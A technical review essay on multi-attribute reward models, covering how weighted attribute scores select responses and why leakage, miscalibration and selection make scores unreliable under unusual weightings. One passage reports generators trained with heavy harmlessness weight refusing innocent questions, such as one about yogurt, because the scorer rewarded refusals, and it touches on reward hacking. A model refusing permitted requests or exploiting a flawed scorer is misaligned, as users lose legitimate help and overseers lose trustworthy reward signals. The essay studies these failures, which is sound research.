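# Reliability of multi-attribute reward models under unusual weightings of their outputs

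## Attribute scores, weightings and selectors

A multi-attribute reward model is a neural network that gives text written by a language model a separate score for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. To choose between responses, someone multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and picks the response with the highest total. The weights can change after training, so the same scores can serve a reader who wants thorough answers and a reader who wants short ones. But the scores may not be as reliable under weights that nobody used when training or checking the model.

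Human judgment is slow and expensive, and training a language model to give responses that people like takes far more judgments than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited number, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores in place of further human judgments. A reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

### One score from comparisons, several from ratings

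The ordinary kind of reward model learns from pairs. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then fit the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that response $y^+$ beats response $y^-$ is

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}}$$

The probability that one response is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training minimises $-\log P$ over the collected pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred responses above those of rejected ones.

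Training on preference pairs discards information because a pair gets the same label whether one response was far better or barely better, as Dorka (2024) points out in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. The scores also have no fixed zero. Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount leaves every preference probability unchanged, so a response scoring 4 on one prompt need not be better than a response scoring 2 on another. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to train on ratings instead.

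With ratings, a person or a language model grades each response on a fixed scale, once per quality. The developer takes a pretrained language model, removes the layer that predicts the next word, and attaches a linear layer with $k$ outputs. The network turns the prompt and response into a vector $h(x,y)$, and each output is a different weighted combination of the entries of that one vector. Training minimises the squared error

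$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(s_i(x,y) - a_i\big)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the rating for quality $i$ and $s_i$ is the model's prediction of it. Each output is a head, and the number it produces is an attribute score. Wang and colleagues hoped that a separate verbosity head would let their model tell length apart from quality, which a model trained on bare preferences can easily confuse.

### Where the ratings come from

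Much of this work rests on two families of ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had about 200 contractors in the United States rate 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- helpfulness, the overall quality of the response;
- correctness, the presence of all pertinent facts without errors;
- coherence, consistency and clarity of expression;
- complexity, how much expertise it would take to write the response;
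- verbosity, the amount of detail.

A 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model wrote four responses to each prompt, and raters graded each response without comparing it to the others. The complexity and verbosity scores describe a response without rating its quality, so whether a 4 is better than a lower score depends on the user.

The successor dataset, HelpSteer2, is smaller and more carefully annotated. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three raters graded each response. The raters came from a pool of about 1,000 and graded the two responses one after the other. The guidelines distinguish verbosity from length. Raters judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so two responses with the same number of words can get different ratings.

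Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, replaced the human raters with GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's strongest language model. For each of 63,967 prompts, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each. GPT-4 then graded all four responses together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for each score. Honesty here means expressing uncertainty where the model does not know. UltraFeedback has no verbosity rating. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pipeline for generating preference data, takes its annotation prompts from UltraFeedback's templates.

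Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer, found GPT-4's grades hard to trust while its biases as a rater were unclear and no human had validated the results. Cui and colleagues do have some evidence for GPT-4's ratings. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the response that humans preferred 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets, ahead of most open models at the time. But that model learned from the average of the four aspect ratings, so its accuracy supports the average and is much less direct evidence that individual ratings, such as truthfulness and honesty, track the qualities they name.

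### The weighted score

Given attribute scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and a weighting $w_1, \dots, w_k$, the weighted score of a response is

$$S_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s_i(x,y)$$

Weights can be positive, zero or negative. Doubling all of them doubles every total but leaves every ranking unchanged, so only their proportions affect the ranking. A direction is a weighting scaled to length one (the squares of the weights add up to 1), and with two attributes it can be described by a single angle.

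A pair of rated responses in the HelpSteer2 guidelines shows how much can depend on the weights. The prompt asks for a list of things that prevent and treat eczema. One response is a long list of remedies, from mild soap to phototherapy. The other calls eczema a sign of a tainted body and soul, and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. The table gives the ratings of both responses, along with two weightings. The first is recommended on the model card for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2. The second weights only helpfulness and brevity.

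| | Long list | Spiritual advice | NVIDIA's weights | Helpful and brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Correctness | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Complexity | 4 | 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Verbosity | 4 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Under NVIDIA's weights, the long list scores 6.75 and the spiritual advice scores 2.70. Under the other weighting, the long list scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0 and the spiritual advice scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the worse response wins. The two responses tie when the weighting is about 34 degrees from pure helpfulness, and the weighting of 0.8 and −0.6 is about 37 degrees from it.

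The ratings in this example are correct, and the outcome follows from the weights. Anyone who wants a different outcome would need to change the weights, for example by putting some weight on correctness. A different and less visible failure occurs when the attribute scores are wrong for the responses that a weighting favours, so that the total looks fine but the response is not what the user asked for.

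### Who sets the weights

Most simply, the developer can fix the weights once. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse response. The table shows the weights they found for the 70-billion-parameter model. For a 340-billion-parameter version, NVIDIA recommends 0.3 on helpfulness, 0.74 on correctness, 0.46 on coherence, 0.47 on complexity and −0.33 on verbosity.

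Both weightings are typical: most of the weight is positive and falls on qualities that nearly everyone wants, with a modest penalty for wordiness. Scaled to length one, both put about −0.30 on verbosity, half of what the helpful-and-brief direction puts there. The models' RewardBench accuracies, 88.8% and 92.0%, were obtained with weights chosen to do well on RewardBench, and they don't measure how the same heads would do under very different weights. Wang and colleagues themselves changed the weighting when they used the 70-billion-parameter model to train other models, keeping the weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and dropping those on complexity and verbosity.

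Fixed weights don't suit every prompt, because safety should come first in a request for help with a bomb but not in one for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a second network to set the weights for each prompt. (Haoxiang Wang of the University of Illinois leads this team, and Zhilin Wang of NVIDIA leads the HelpSteer team.) The paper's model, ArmoRM, has 19 heads trained on eight datasets, including HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Haoxiang Wang's team rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. They kept near-duplicates such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness as separate heads because different judges had rated them under different rubrics. No response in the merged data has all 19 ratings, so training skips the missing ones.

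ArmoRM's gating network is a small network with three hidden layers that takes the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. It never receives the response, so all responses to a prompt are scored with the same weights. It was trained by fitting the weighted score to ten datasets of pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the rest of the model was frozen. The attribute heads were trained on ratings instead. Before the weights are applied, a separate correction subtracts some of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, so verbosity can count against a response even though the gating network cannot output a negative weight.

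As a result, ArmoRM's effective direction shifts from prompt to prompt. When an analysis needs a single direction, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, uses the plain average of the 19 heads, which it describes as an approximation.

The third arrangement lets the user set the weights, so unusual weightings are most likely to occur here. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Directional Preference Alignment (DPA). The user states a preference as a direction, and the language model should then produce a response with a high weighted score in that direction. The paper's main example is 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, which is the helpful-and-brief weighting in the table above.

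DPA's reward model has ten heads, five trained on HelpSteer's attributes and five on UltraFeedback's, with every rating rescaled to 0–100. The weighted score uses only two quantities, verbosity and "helpfulness". Verbosity comes from the HelpSteer head, which was trained on human ratings of one model's responses. "Helpfulness" is the average of UltraFeedback's four aspects, which GPT-4 rated for responses from 17 models. Because truthfulness is one of those aspects, a false answer would lose more under DPA than it did in the eczema example.

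The reward model scores responses during training, and the language model learns to follow the direction by itself. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a prompt and sample five directions for it, from a limited range.
2. For each direction, write the numbers into the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message) and generate 16 responses.
3. Compute the weighted score of all 16 in that direction, keep the highest and discard the other 15.
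4. Fine-tune the language model on the responses kept, with the direction still in the system prompt.

Wang and colleagues ran four such rounds on Mistral-7B, a small open model, alternating between two halves of the UltraFeedback prompts so that a model never generated responses to prompts it had just trained on. The starting model had not been trained on directions, so for the first round they substituted a model trained with SteerLM, an older method in which the user specifies target scores instead of weights.

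Wang and colleagues chose directions because SteerLM lets users request combinations of scores that may be impossible to achieve. For example, a user can ask for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. Such a summary may not exist, and the model's behaviour is then unpredictable. Directions avoid this problem because some response always has the highest weighted score. This is an advantage, but it also means that the procedure will select a response for any direction, including one where the scores are no longer very meaningful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward model is biased or misses the subtleties of a preference, DPA may worsen the shortcoming.

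### What people do with the weighted score

A selector is any procedure that keeps the responses with the highest weighted score. The simplest is best-of-n, which draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the top one. It doesn't change the language model, and a larger $n$ makes the selection stricter. Cui and colleagues used best-of-n with their single-score reward model to improve a chat model's answers.

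Selectors also choose training data. Steps 2 to 4 of DPA are best-of-16 followed by fine-tuning. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They used these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferred and rejected responses. Any error in the scores at either extreme carries over into the new model.

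Reinforcement learning fits the definition of a selector only loosely, since it discards no responses outright. The language model generates responses, the weighted score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In the widely used variant GRPO, the model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and an update makes those that scored well relative to the group more likely and the rest less likely. Over many updates, this can shift a model's output much further than picking one response out of 16 does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses preference reward models as the main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer.

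The multi-attribute designs date from 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA has deprecated the hosted version of its five-attribute *nemotron-4-340b-reward*. Its later model, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, combines Bradley-Terry and regression training but returns a single score, comparable only between responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM is the one researchers still use as a scorer. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses it to pick out instructions that need rewriting and to label the better of two responses. The majority human judgment matched ArmoRM's on 76.7% of the rewriting decisions and 71.4% of the labels.

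Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, train language models to balance pairs of objectives, such as helpfulness and brevity, and use ArmoRM to score each objective separately on 400 held-out prompts. This puts all the weight on one head at a time. ArmoRM's RewardBench results come from the gated sum of all 19 heads, so they provide little evidence that any head is reliable when used alone.

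## What makes a weighting unusual, and what must hold for the scores to survive it

Tsoi and Dönmez used a single ArmoRM head as a scorer, which is a weighting that nobody has checked. Several other kinds of weighting are also unchecked, and some are much riskier than others.

### Four kinds of unusual weighting

The mildest case is a new weighting that lies between familiar ones. Suppose a developer has checked weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and of 0.7 and 0.3, and a user asks for 0.6 and 0.4. The error in a response's weighted score there is the average of its errors at the two checked weightings, so it can't be larger than the worse of them.

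Some researchers call a weighting "unseen" even when it is close to one used in training, which makes the test sound harder than it is. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow 11 weightings of two objectives, from [0, 1] to [1, 0] in steps of 0.1, and then tested it on random weightings in between. They describe this as interpolation, but they also write that the model copes with preferences that "significantly differ" from those in training. Every test weight is within 0.05 of a trained one, and every test direction is within about 6 degrees of a trained one, so the test doesn't show how the model handles weightings further from those in training.

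A second case puts nearly all the weight on one attribute. The other scores then have little effect, though they may have been offsetting errors in that attribute's score. If a truthfulness head gives high scores to evasive answers, a helpfulness head that gives them low scores can keep them from ranking first, but they would rank first if the truthfulness head were used alone.

Reversing the sign of a weight changes which scoring errors the selector favours. If the weight on verbosity goes from positive to negative, the selector switches from favouring responses whose verbosity the head overrates to favouring those whose verbosity it underrates, such as a rambling answer that gets a low verbosity score. Someone who has only checked the overrated responses knows very little about the underrated ones.

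Finally, a user can ask a language model to follow a direction outside the range it was trained on. The DPA model, for example, was trained on only some directions. This case can overlap with the others, but it concerns the model that writes the responses, and the reward model may still be reliable.

### Generator failures and scorer failures

The generator is the language model that writes responses, and the scorer is the reward model that rates them. In a generator failure, the generator has never learned to follow a weighting and writes poor responses for it. A good scorer will give those responses low weighted scores, which makes the problem visible. In a scorer failure, a response gets a high weighted score even though it isn't what the user asked for.

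Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, prove a short lemma about how generator failures arise. Suppose training draws weightings at random, and a share $\varepsilon$ of them fall in a region that is hard to serve. Compare two generators. One scores $\Delta$ points higher than the other on the ordinary weightings and $\Delta$ points lower on the hard ones. Its advantage on average is

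$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta - \varepsilon\Delta = (1-2\varepsilon)\Delta$$

which is positive whenever the hard region makes up less than half of the draws. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 5$, the average rises by 4 points while everyone in the hard region gets 5 points less. Training that maximises the average score will therefore prefer the generator that neglects them. The lemma takes the scores at face value throughout, so it is a result about generators and has no bearing on whether the scores are true.

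The weightings that need more training are hard to identify in advance. Lee and colleagues found that drawing weightings mostly near an even split worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the same choice collapsed the range of trade-offs the model could produce, and drawing more extreme weightings restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, shifts the draws during training towards the weightings the generator performs worst on. On BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful prompts, the weighted score at the worst-performing mix of harmlessness and helpfulness was 0.76 with MAESTRO and 0.41 with the best of four other methods.

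The same paper also contains a clear scorer failure. Lee and colleagues trained generators on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the generators refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness reward model, which played no part in training, gave them low ones. (Each attribute here has its own reward model instead of a head on a shared network, but the weighted sum works the same way.)

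More training at harmlessness-heavy weightings wouldn't fix this and would probably make the refusals more common, because the training scores count them as successes. The problem didn't appear on BeaverTails, where refusing is often correct, so a developer who checked the harmlessness scorer only on those prompts could have missed it.

What exactly goes wrong in a scorer when the weights change? A head never receives the weights, so a given response gets the same attribute scores under every weighting. Write $a_i$ for the true value of attribute $i$, $e_i = s_i - a_i$ for the error in its score, and $A_w = \sum_i w_i a_i$ for the true weighted value. Then

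$$S_w - A_w = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i e_i$$

The weights affect the total error only by changing how the errors on a response combine and which responses the selector keeps. If the helpfulness and verbosity scores of a response are both 10 points too high, weights of 0.8 and 0.6 give a total error of 14 points, while weights of 0.8 and −0.6 give 2. If the two errors have opposite signs, these totals swap. A check under one weighting can therefore miss errors that matter a great deal under another.

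### From valid scores to a valid sum

If each score exactly equaled the true attribute, every weighted sum of the scores would be valid too. No head is that accurate, and under the weaker kinds of validity that developers can check, a weighted sum can be invalid even when each score is valid.

A common check is whether each head ranks pairs of responses correctly, but heads that pass it can still produce a weighted sum that picks the wrong response. Suppose response A is 10 points more helpful than response B, and B is 10 points more correct than A. The heads rank the pair correctly on both qualities, but they score the helpfulness gap as 15 points and the correctness gap as 5. A user sets weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on correctness. By the true values, B wins by 6 − 4 = 2 points. By the scores, A wins by 6 − 3 = 3 points. This can happen even when the new weights are only mildly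 unusual, because the size of the gaps matters whenever one quality is traded against another.

Another check is whether each head's error averages zero over a test set. If every head passes, the error of any weighted score also averages zero over the same responses. But the responses that a selector keeps are not typical, and their errors may be much larger.

For the argument to work with imperfect scores, four conditions need to hold, at least approximately:

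1. Each score measures the attribute it is named after. Leakage, such as a helpfulness score that rises with length, breaks this condition.
2. The scores are calibrated together: among responses given the same full set of scores, each true attribute averages its own score.
3. Noise is small under the chosen weights. If two qualities usually rise together, giving them opposite signs cancels much of the real difference between responses but leaves the noise.
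4. The chosen responses resemble those on which someone tested the model. Selection strains this condition, and the winner's curse means that the top response tends to be worse than its score.

A generator could serve every weighting perfectly and all four conditions could still fail.

### Robust Preference Selection

Most work on steerable language models leaves these conditions unstated. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the reward model is "well-calibrated and provides meaningful scores across the entire preference space", including in directions that are out of distribution (unlike those in training).

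Their method, Robust Preference Selection (RPS), is a remedy for generator failure. The idea is that a generator that does badly in one direction may do better in nearby ones. RPS works as follows:

1. Take the user's target direction and collect other directions within a fixed angle of it. Keep the $k$ closest.
2. Ask the generator for one response in each of these $k$ directions.
3. Score every response in the target direction and return the one with the highest weighted score.

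Mao and colleagues used five candidates and a limit of 30 degrees. They compared RPS with a baseline that draws five responses in the target direction itself and also returns the one with the highest weighted score, so both methods use the same amount of compute. The targets were eight combinations of helpfulness and verbosity, from 10 to 45 degrees in steps of five. The weights are 0.98 on helpfulness and 0.17 on verbosity at 10 degrees, and 0.71 on both at 45 degrees.

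They tested three generators built on Mistral-7B: the DPA model; Zephyr-7B-Beta, trained with DPO; and Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback (2,000), HelpSteer (503) and HelpSteer2 (518). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared the responses in pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the comparison. For HelpSteer2, Mao and colleagues also paid crowd workers to judge two of the directions, taking the majority vote of three workers per prompt.

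The table shows how often RPS beat the baseline, in percent, at the smallest and largest angles. A value of 50 means no difference.

| Generator | Prompts | GPT-4o-mini, 10° | GPT-4o-mini, 45° | Claude, 10° | Claude, 45° | Humans, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | UltraFeedback | 55.1 | 69.1 | 53.4 | 57.6 | – |
| DPA | HelpSteer | 56.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 52.2 | – |
| DPA | HelpSteer2 | 54.9 | 68.8 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 72.1 |
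| DPO | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 52.5 | – |
| DPO | HelpSteer | 51.7 | 54.5 | 52.1 | 52.4 | – |
| DPO | HelpSteer2 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 51.5 | 50.4 |
| SFT | UltraFeedback | 51.8 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 50.6 | – |
| SFT | HelpSteer | 54.3 | 59.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 | – |
| SFT | HelpSteer2 | 52.1 | 94.3 | 52.3 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

RPS seems to help the DPA model at large angles, and the human result on HelpSteer2 supports this, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. On UltraFeedback at 45 degrees, RPS won 69.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 57.6% with Claude. On HelpSteer, RPS's win rate for the DPA model with Claude as judge peaked at 58.9% at 20 degrees and then fell to 52.2%, so the claim that the advantage grows with the angle holds only for GPT-4o-mini.

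The DPO model gains almost nothing. With about 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points, so the DPO model's 50.4% and 51.5% are indistinguishable from a tie. In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with three candidates instead of five, it averaged 49.4%. At 20 degrees, the human raters saw no clear difference for the DPA model either (50.6%).

The largest and strangest number in the table is the SFT model's 94.3% win rate on HelpSteer2 under GPT-4o-mini, up from 52.1%. Its win rate is also above 80% at 45 degrees under the other judges. Mao and colleagues describe the SFT model's gains as less tied to the angle, which doesn't fit this steep rise. They suggest that RPS guides models without preference training, but this doesn't explain why the effect is so much bigger on HelpSteer2 than on UltraFeedback.

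### Were the directions outside the trained range?

All eight RPS targets lie 10 to 45 degrees outside the range of angles used to train the DPA model. In the implementation section of the DPA paper, Wang and colleagues state that they drew angles uniformly between −45 and 0 degrees, so the verbosity weight was zero or negative throughout training. It is positive in all eight targets. The description of DPA's validation test puts the far end of its range at +45 degrees, which conflicts with the training range and looks like a sign error. The usage example on Haoxiang Wang's model card for the generator is at −15 degrees, within the training range.

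The other two generators were not trained to follow directions, so they have no trained range of directions. They receive the weights as part of the prompt. A direction of 10 degrees is as new to them as one of 45, so distance from training can't explain the SFT model's results.

RPS is supposed to work by borrowing from directions that the generator knows well, but that can't fully explain the DPA model's results either. With a target of 45 degrees and a limit of 30, the neighbours lie between 15 and 75 degrees, all outside the trained range. Neighbours beyond 45 degrees also have a helpfulness weight below 0.71, which is about the lowest value that the model card recommends. Only targets of 30 degrees or less have neighbours that reach the trained range, but GPT-4o-mini recorded the largest gains at 45. Perhaps the generator does less badly at 15 degrees than at 45, or perhaps varying the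 prompt produces a more diverse set of responses. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

None of the eight targets has a negative weight, so RPS never tested the scorer with a reversed sign. Wang and colleagues left positive verbosity weights out of DPA's training because helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, so maximising helpfulness already makes responses longer. Rewarding both is easy for the scorer because the two rarely conflict. Rewarding helpfulness and brevity, at about −37 degrees, is much harder for the scorer, although the DPA generator was trained on such weightings. RPS tested only directions that were new to the generator but fairly easy for the scorer.

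Weak evidence suggests that DPA's scores are imperfect even inside the trained range. The DPA model offered better trade-offs than Zephyr when scored by DPA's own reward model, but it was only competitive with Zephyr on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4-turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4-turbo have different preferences. The evidence is weak because the benchmark does not account for the weights that the user asked for.

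### What the theorem proves

Mao and colleagues also offer a theorem that the best of $k$ responses from neighbouring directions has a higher expected weighted score than the best of $k$ responses from the target direction. The theorem assumes that the generator does better in each neighbouring direction, judged by that direction, than in the target direction, judged by the target. It also assumes smoothness, meaning that a response's weighted score changes little when the direction turns a little.

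The smoothness condition sounds like a demand on the quality of the reward model, but it holds for any bounded scores. Let $s$ be the list of a response's attribute scores, $R$ the greatest length that this list can have as a vector, and $\alpha$ the angle in radians between directions $v$ and $v'$. Then

$$|v \cdot s - v' \cdot s| \le \|v - v'\|\,\|s\| \le 2R\sin(\alpha/2) \le R\alpha$$

This derivation doesn't use the true attributes, so even a reward model that assigned random numbers between 0 and 100 would satisfy the bound. The bound is also loose, because with two scores on that scale it allows the weighted score to change by up to 73 points when the weighting rotates by 30 degrees.

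Mao and colleagues checked smoothness on HelpSteer2 by turning directions slightly and recomputing the weighted scores. Their detailed results show correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 after a turn of 5 degrees and 0.93 to 0.96 after 10, although the main text gives 0.98 to 0.99 for both. They did not report the correlation at 30 degrees, the limit that RPS uses. The check also compares the scorer with itself, so the correlation can be high even if both weighted scores share an error.

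They acknowledge that the approximation can break down where preferences change abruptly, for example at a hard safety threshold. But a weighted sum of bounded scores changes gradually as the direction of the weights changes. If the user's real preferences change abruptly, the scores fail to capture this.

There is also a gap in the theorem itself. Suppose the target is 45 degrees and there is one neighbour at 15 degrees. For simplicity, let the generator always produce the same response in each direction, with these scores:

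| Response written for | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Weighted score in its own direction | Weighted score at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 80 | 20 | 82.5 | 70.7 |
| 45° | 50 | 60 | 77.8 | 77.8 |

Both of the theorem's assumptions hold, since the generator does better at 15 degrees by that direction's standard (82.5 against 77.8) and the scores are bounded. Yet at the target, which the user asked for, the neighbour's response is worse by about 7 points. Ruling this out requires the neighbour's advantage to be larger than the change in score caused by turning the direction, but the theorem only requires the advantage to be positive.

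Even with that repair, the theorem would show only that RPS finds responses with higher weighted scores. Whether those responses are better for the user depends on the assumption Mao and colleagues stated at the start.

### What the win rates measure

The win rates come from outside judges, but they mostly test the generator rather than that assumption. RPS and the baseline use the same reward model, in the same direction, to choose among five responses. Even if the reward model chose at random, RPS would still win more than half of the comparisons as long as the neighbouring directions produced better responses on average. Judges could test the reward model by comparing the highest-scoring of a single method's five responses with another of the five picked at random. Mao and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

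The judges also applied a different standard from the weighted score. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini and Claude gave the two weights and an overriding rule that factually wrong, unsafe or misleading content should lose "regardless of verbosity". The rule is sensible for choosing answers, but it lets RPS win a comparison by being more accurate, even if its balance of helpfulness and detail is no closer to what the user requested.

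The override is also only as reliable as the judge. One example in the paper is the prompt "explain master slave replication nsql", which is probably a misspelt question about NoSQL databases. Both responses explain NSQ, a messaging platform, and GPT-4o-mini picked the more detailed one.

The human raters used yet another definition of verbosity, based on how appropriate the length is, and were instructed to count needless length or repetition against a response. A verbosity score rises with the amount of detail, so at 45 degrees the reward model is supposed to favour some longer answers that a human rater should penalise.

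A more basic problem is that the scores may not have measured verbosity. Mao and colleagues write that they took the reward model's first output as helpfulness and its sixth as verbosity. Verbosity is the sixth attribute named in the model's text prompt, but the outputs come in a different order. According to Haoxiang Wang's model card, the fifth output is HelpSteer's verbosity and the sixth is UltraFeedback's overall score.

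An example in the model card shows the difference. For a bare list of nine synonyms for "beautiful", the first output is 69.0, the fifth is 35.9 and the sixth is 63.8. At 45 degrees, the weighted score is 74 if it combines the first output with the fifth, and 94 if it combines the first with the sixth. The helpfulness score also differs from DPA's. The first output is HelpSteer's helpfulness, while DPA averages four UltraFeedback outputs, which gives 57.6 for this response.

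If the experiments followed the written description, RPS chose responses by a mix of helpfulness and overall quality and did not use a verbosity score. The condition that each score measures its named attribute would then fail completely. This failure could easily go unnoticed, because the smoothness bound holds for any output of the model, and judges who care about quality would still tend to like responses chosen by an overall quality score.

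## When an attribute's score measures something else

If Mao and colleagues scored responses the way they describe, their "verbosity" score measured overall quality. Most faults of this kind are partial. A verbosity head might respond mainly to verbosity but also score helpful answers slightly higher. Leakage is any such dependence of an attribute's score on another attribute or on a surface feature such as length. The same leakage can be harmless under one weighting and work against the user under another.

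### What correlated scores can mean

A correlation between two heads' scores does not by itself show leakage. Helpfulness and correctness, for example, may go together because answers full of errors are rarely helpful. Accurate heads would then give correlated scores without any leakage.

The correlation can also come from halo, a rater's tendency to let an overall impression influence the ratings of separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for halo in human raters back to Thorndike in 1920, and has AI judges consider one criterion at a time to avoid it. A head trained on ratings with halo learns to reproduce it. Testing the head on fresh ratings from the same raters won't reveal the fault, because those ratings have the same halo.

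The head may instead have learned a shortcut. If longer responses in the training data were usually more helpful, the head may predict helpfulness partly from length, which works until a language model writes long answers that aren't helpful. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a subtler shortcut in models with several heads. If one type of prompt mostly comes with labels for one objective, the network may treat the type of prompt as a cause of the reward. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the objective from the reward model's internal representation, while training the reward model to make that prediction fail. ArmoRM could have this problem because its merged datasets rate different attributes.

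Length bias may be a smaller problem in recent AI judges than it used to be. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 of them and found a verbosity bias below 0.011, but it used only one set of instructions for comparing two responses. The result doesn't cover heads that score one attribute at a time.

A correlation between two scores can't show whether the attributes themselves are correlated or one head is partly measuring the other attribute. Suppose true helpfulness and true verbosity are unrelated and vary equally, but the verbosity head adds half a point for each point of helpfulness. The two scores then correlate at $0.5/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.45$. Perfectly accurate heads would produce the same correlation if the true attributes correlated at 0.45. But when a user trades helpfulness against verbosity, only the accurate heads give the requested balance.

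### Stated and effective weights

Leakage is easier to reason about as a matrix. Let $a$ be the list of a response's true attributes, $s$ the list of its scores, and $\varepsilon$ random noise, and suppose that

$$s = La + \varepsilon$$

The entry $L_{ij}$ is the number of points that head $i$'s score rises when true attribute $j$ rises by one unit and the other attributes stay the same. Without leakage, $L$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the weights gives

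$$S_w = w^\top s = (L^\top w)^\top a + w^\top \varepsilon$$

The selector therefore behaves as if the heads had no leakage and the user had chosen the effective weights $L^\top w$ instead of the stated weights $w$.

In the example, with helpfulness first and verbosity second,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L^\top w = \begin{pmatrix} w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

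| Stated helpfulness | Stated verbosity | Effective helpfulness | Effective verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 0.447 | −0.894 | 0 | −0.894 |
| 0.3 | −0.954 | −0.177 | −0.954 |

A user who sets weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity is willing to accept 1.33 units of extra verbosity for one more unit of helpfulness. The selector allows only 0.83, because helpfulness leaks into the verbosity score and is partly penalized there. At weights of 0.447 and −0.894, this penalty cancels the credit for helpfulness, so helpfulness no longer affects the choice. If the relative penalty on verbosity is any heavier, helpfulness has a negative effective weight, and the selector picks the less helpful of two equally verbose responses.

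The same fault is harder to notice when both weights are positive. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the selector overvalues helpfulness somewhat, but both effective weights keep their sign. If the true attributes correlate at 0.5 and there is no noise, the weighted score correlates with the true weighted value at 0.996 for these weights, at 0.92 for 0.8 and −0.6, and at 0.87 for 0.447 and −0.894. In the last case the selector ignores helpfulness, yet a correlation of 0.87 would look respectable in a validation report.

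Leakage in the other direction is the more familiar length bias. If the helpfulness head adds half a point per unit of verbosity, the effective weight on verbosity is $w_2 + 0.5\,w_1$. A user who sets weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity gets a verbosity penalty of only 0.2, and one who sets 0.9 and −0.44 gets practically none. Developers are more likely to notice this fault because it does the most damage at mild penalties, close to the weights they usually check.

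Surface features without their own head need extra columns in the matrix. If length adds the same amount $c$ to every score, its effective weight is $c$ times the sum of the weights. This is $1.4c$ for two weights of 0.7 and zero for weights of 0.7 and −0.7. A bias that all heads share is worst when all the weights are positive, so unusual weightings are not always more exposed to leakage.

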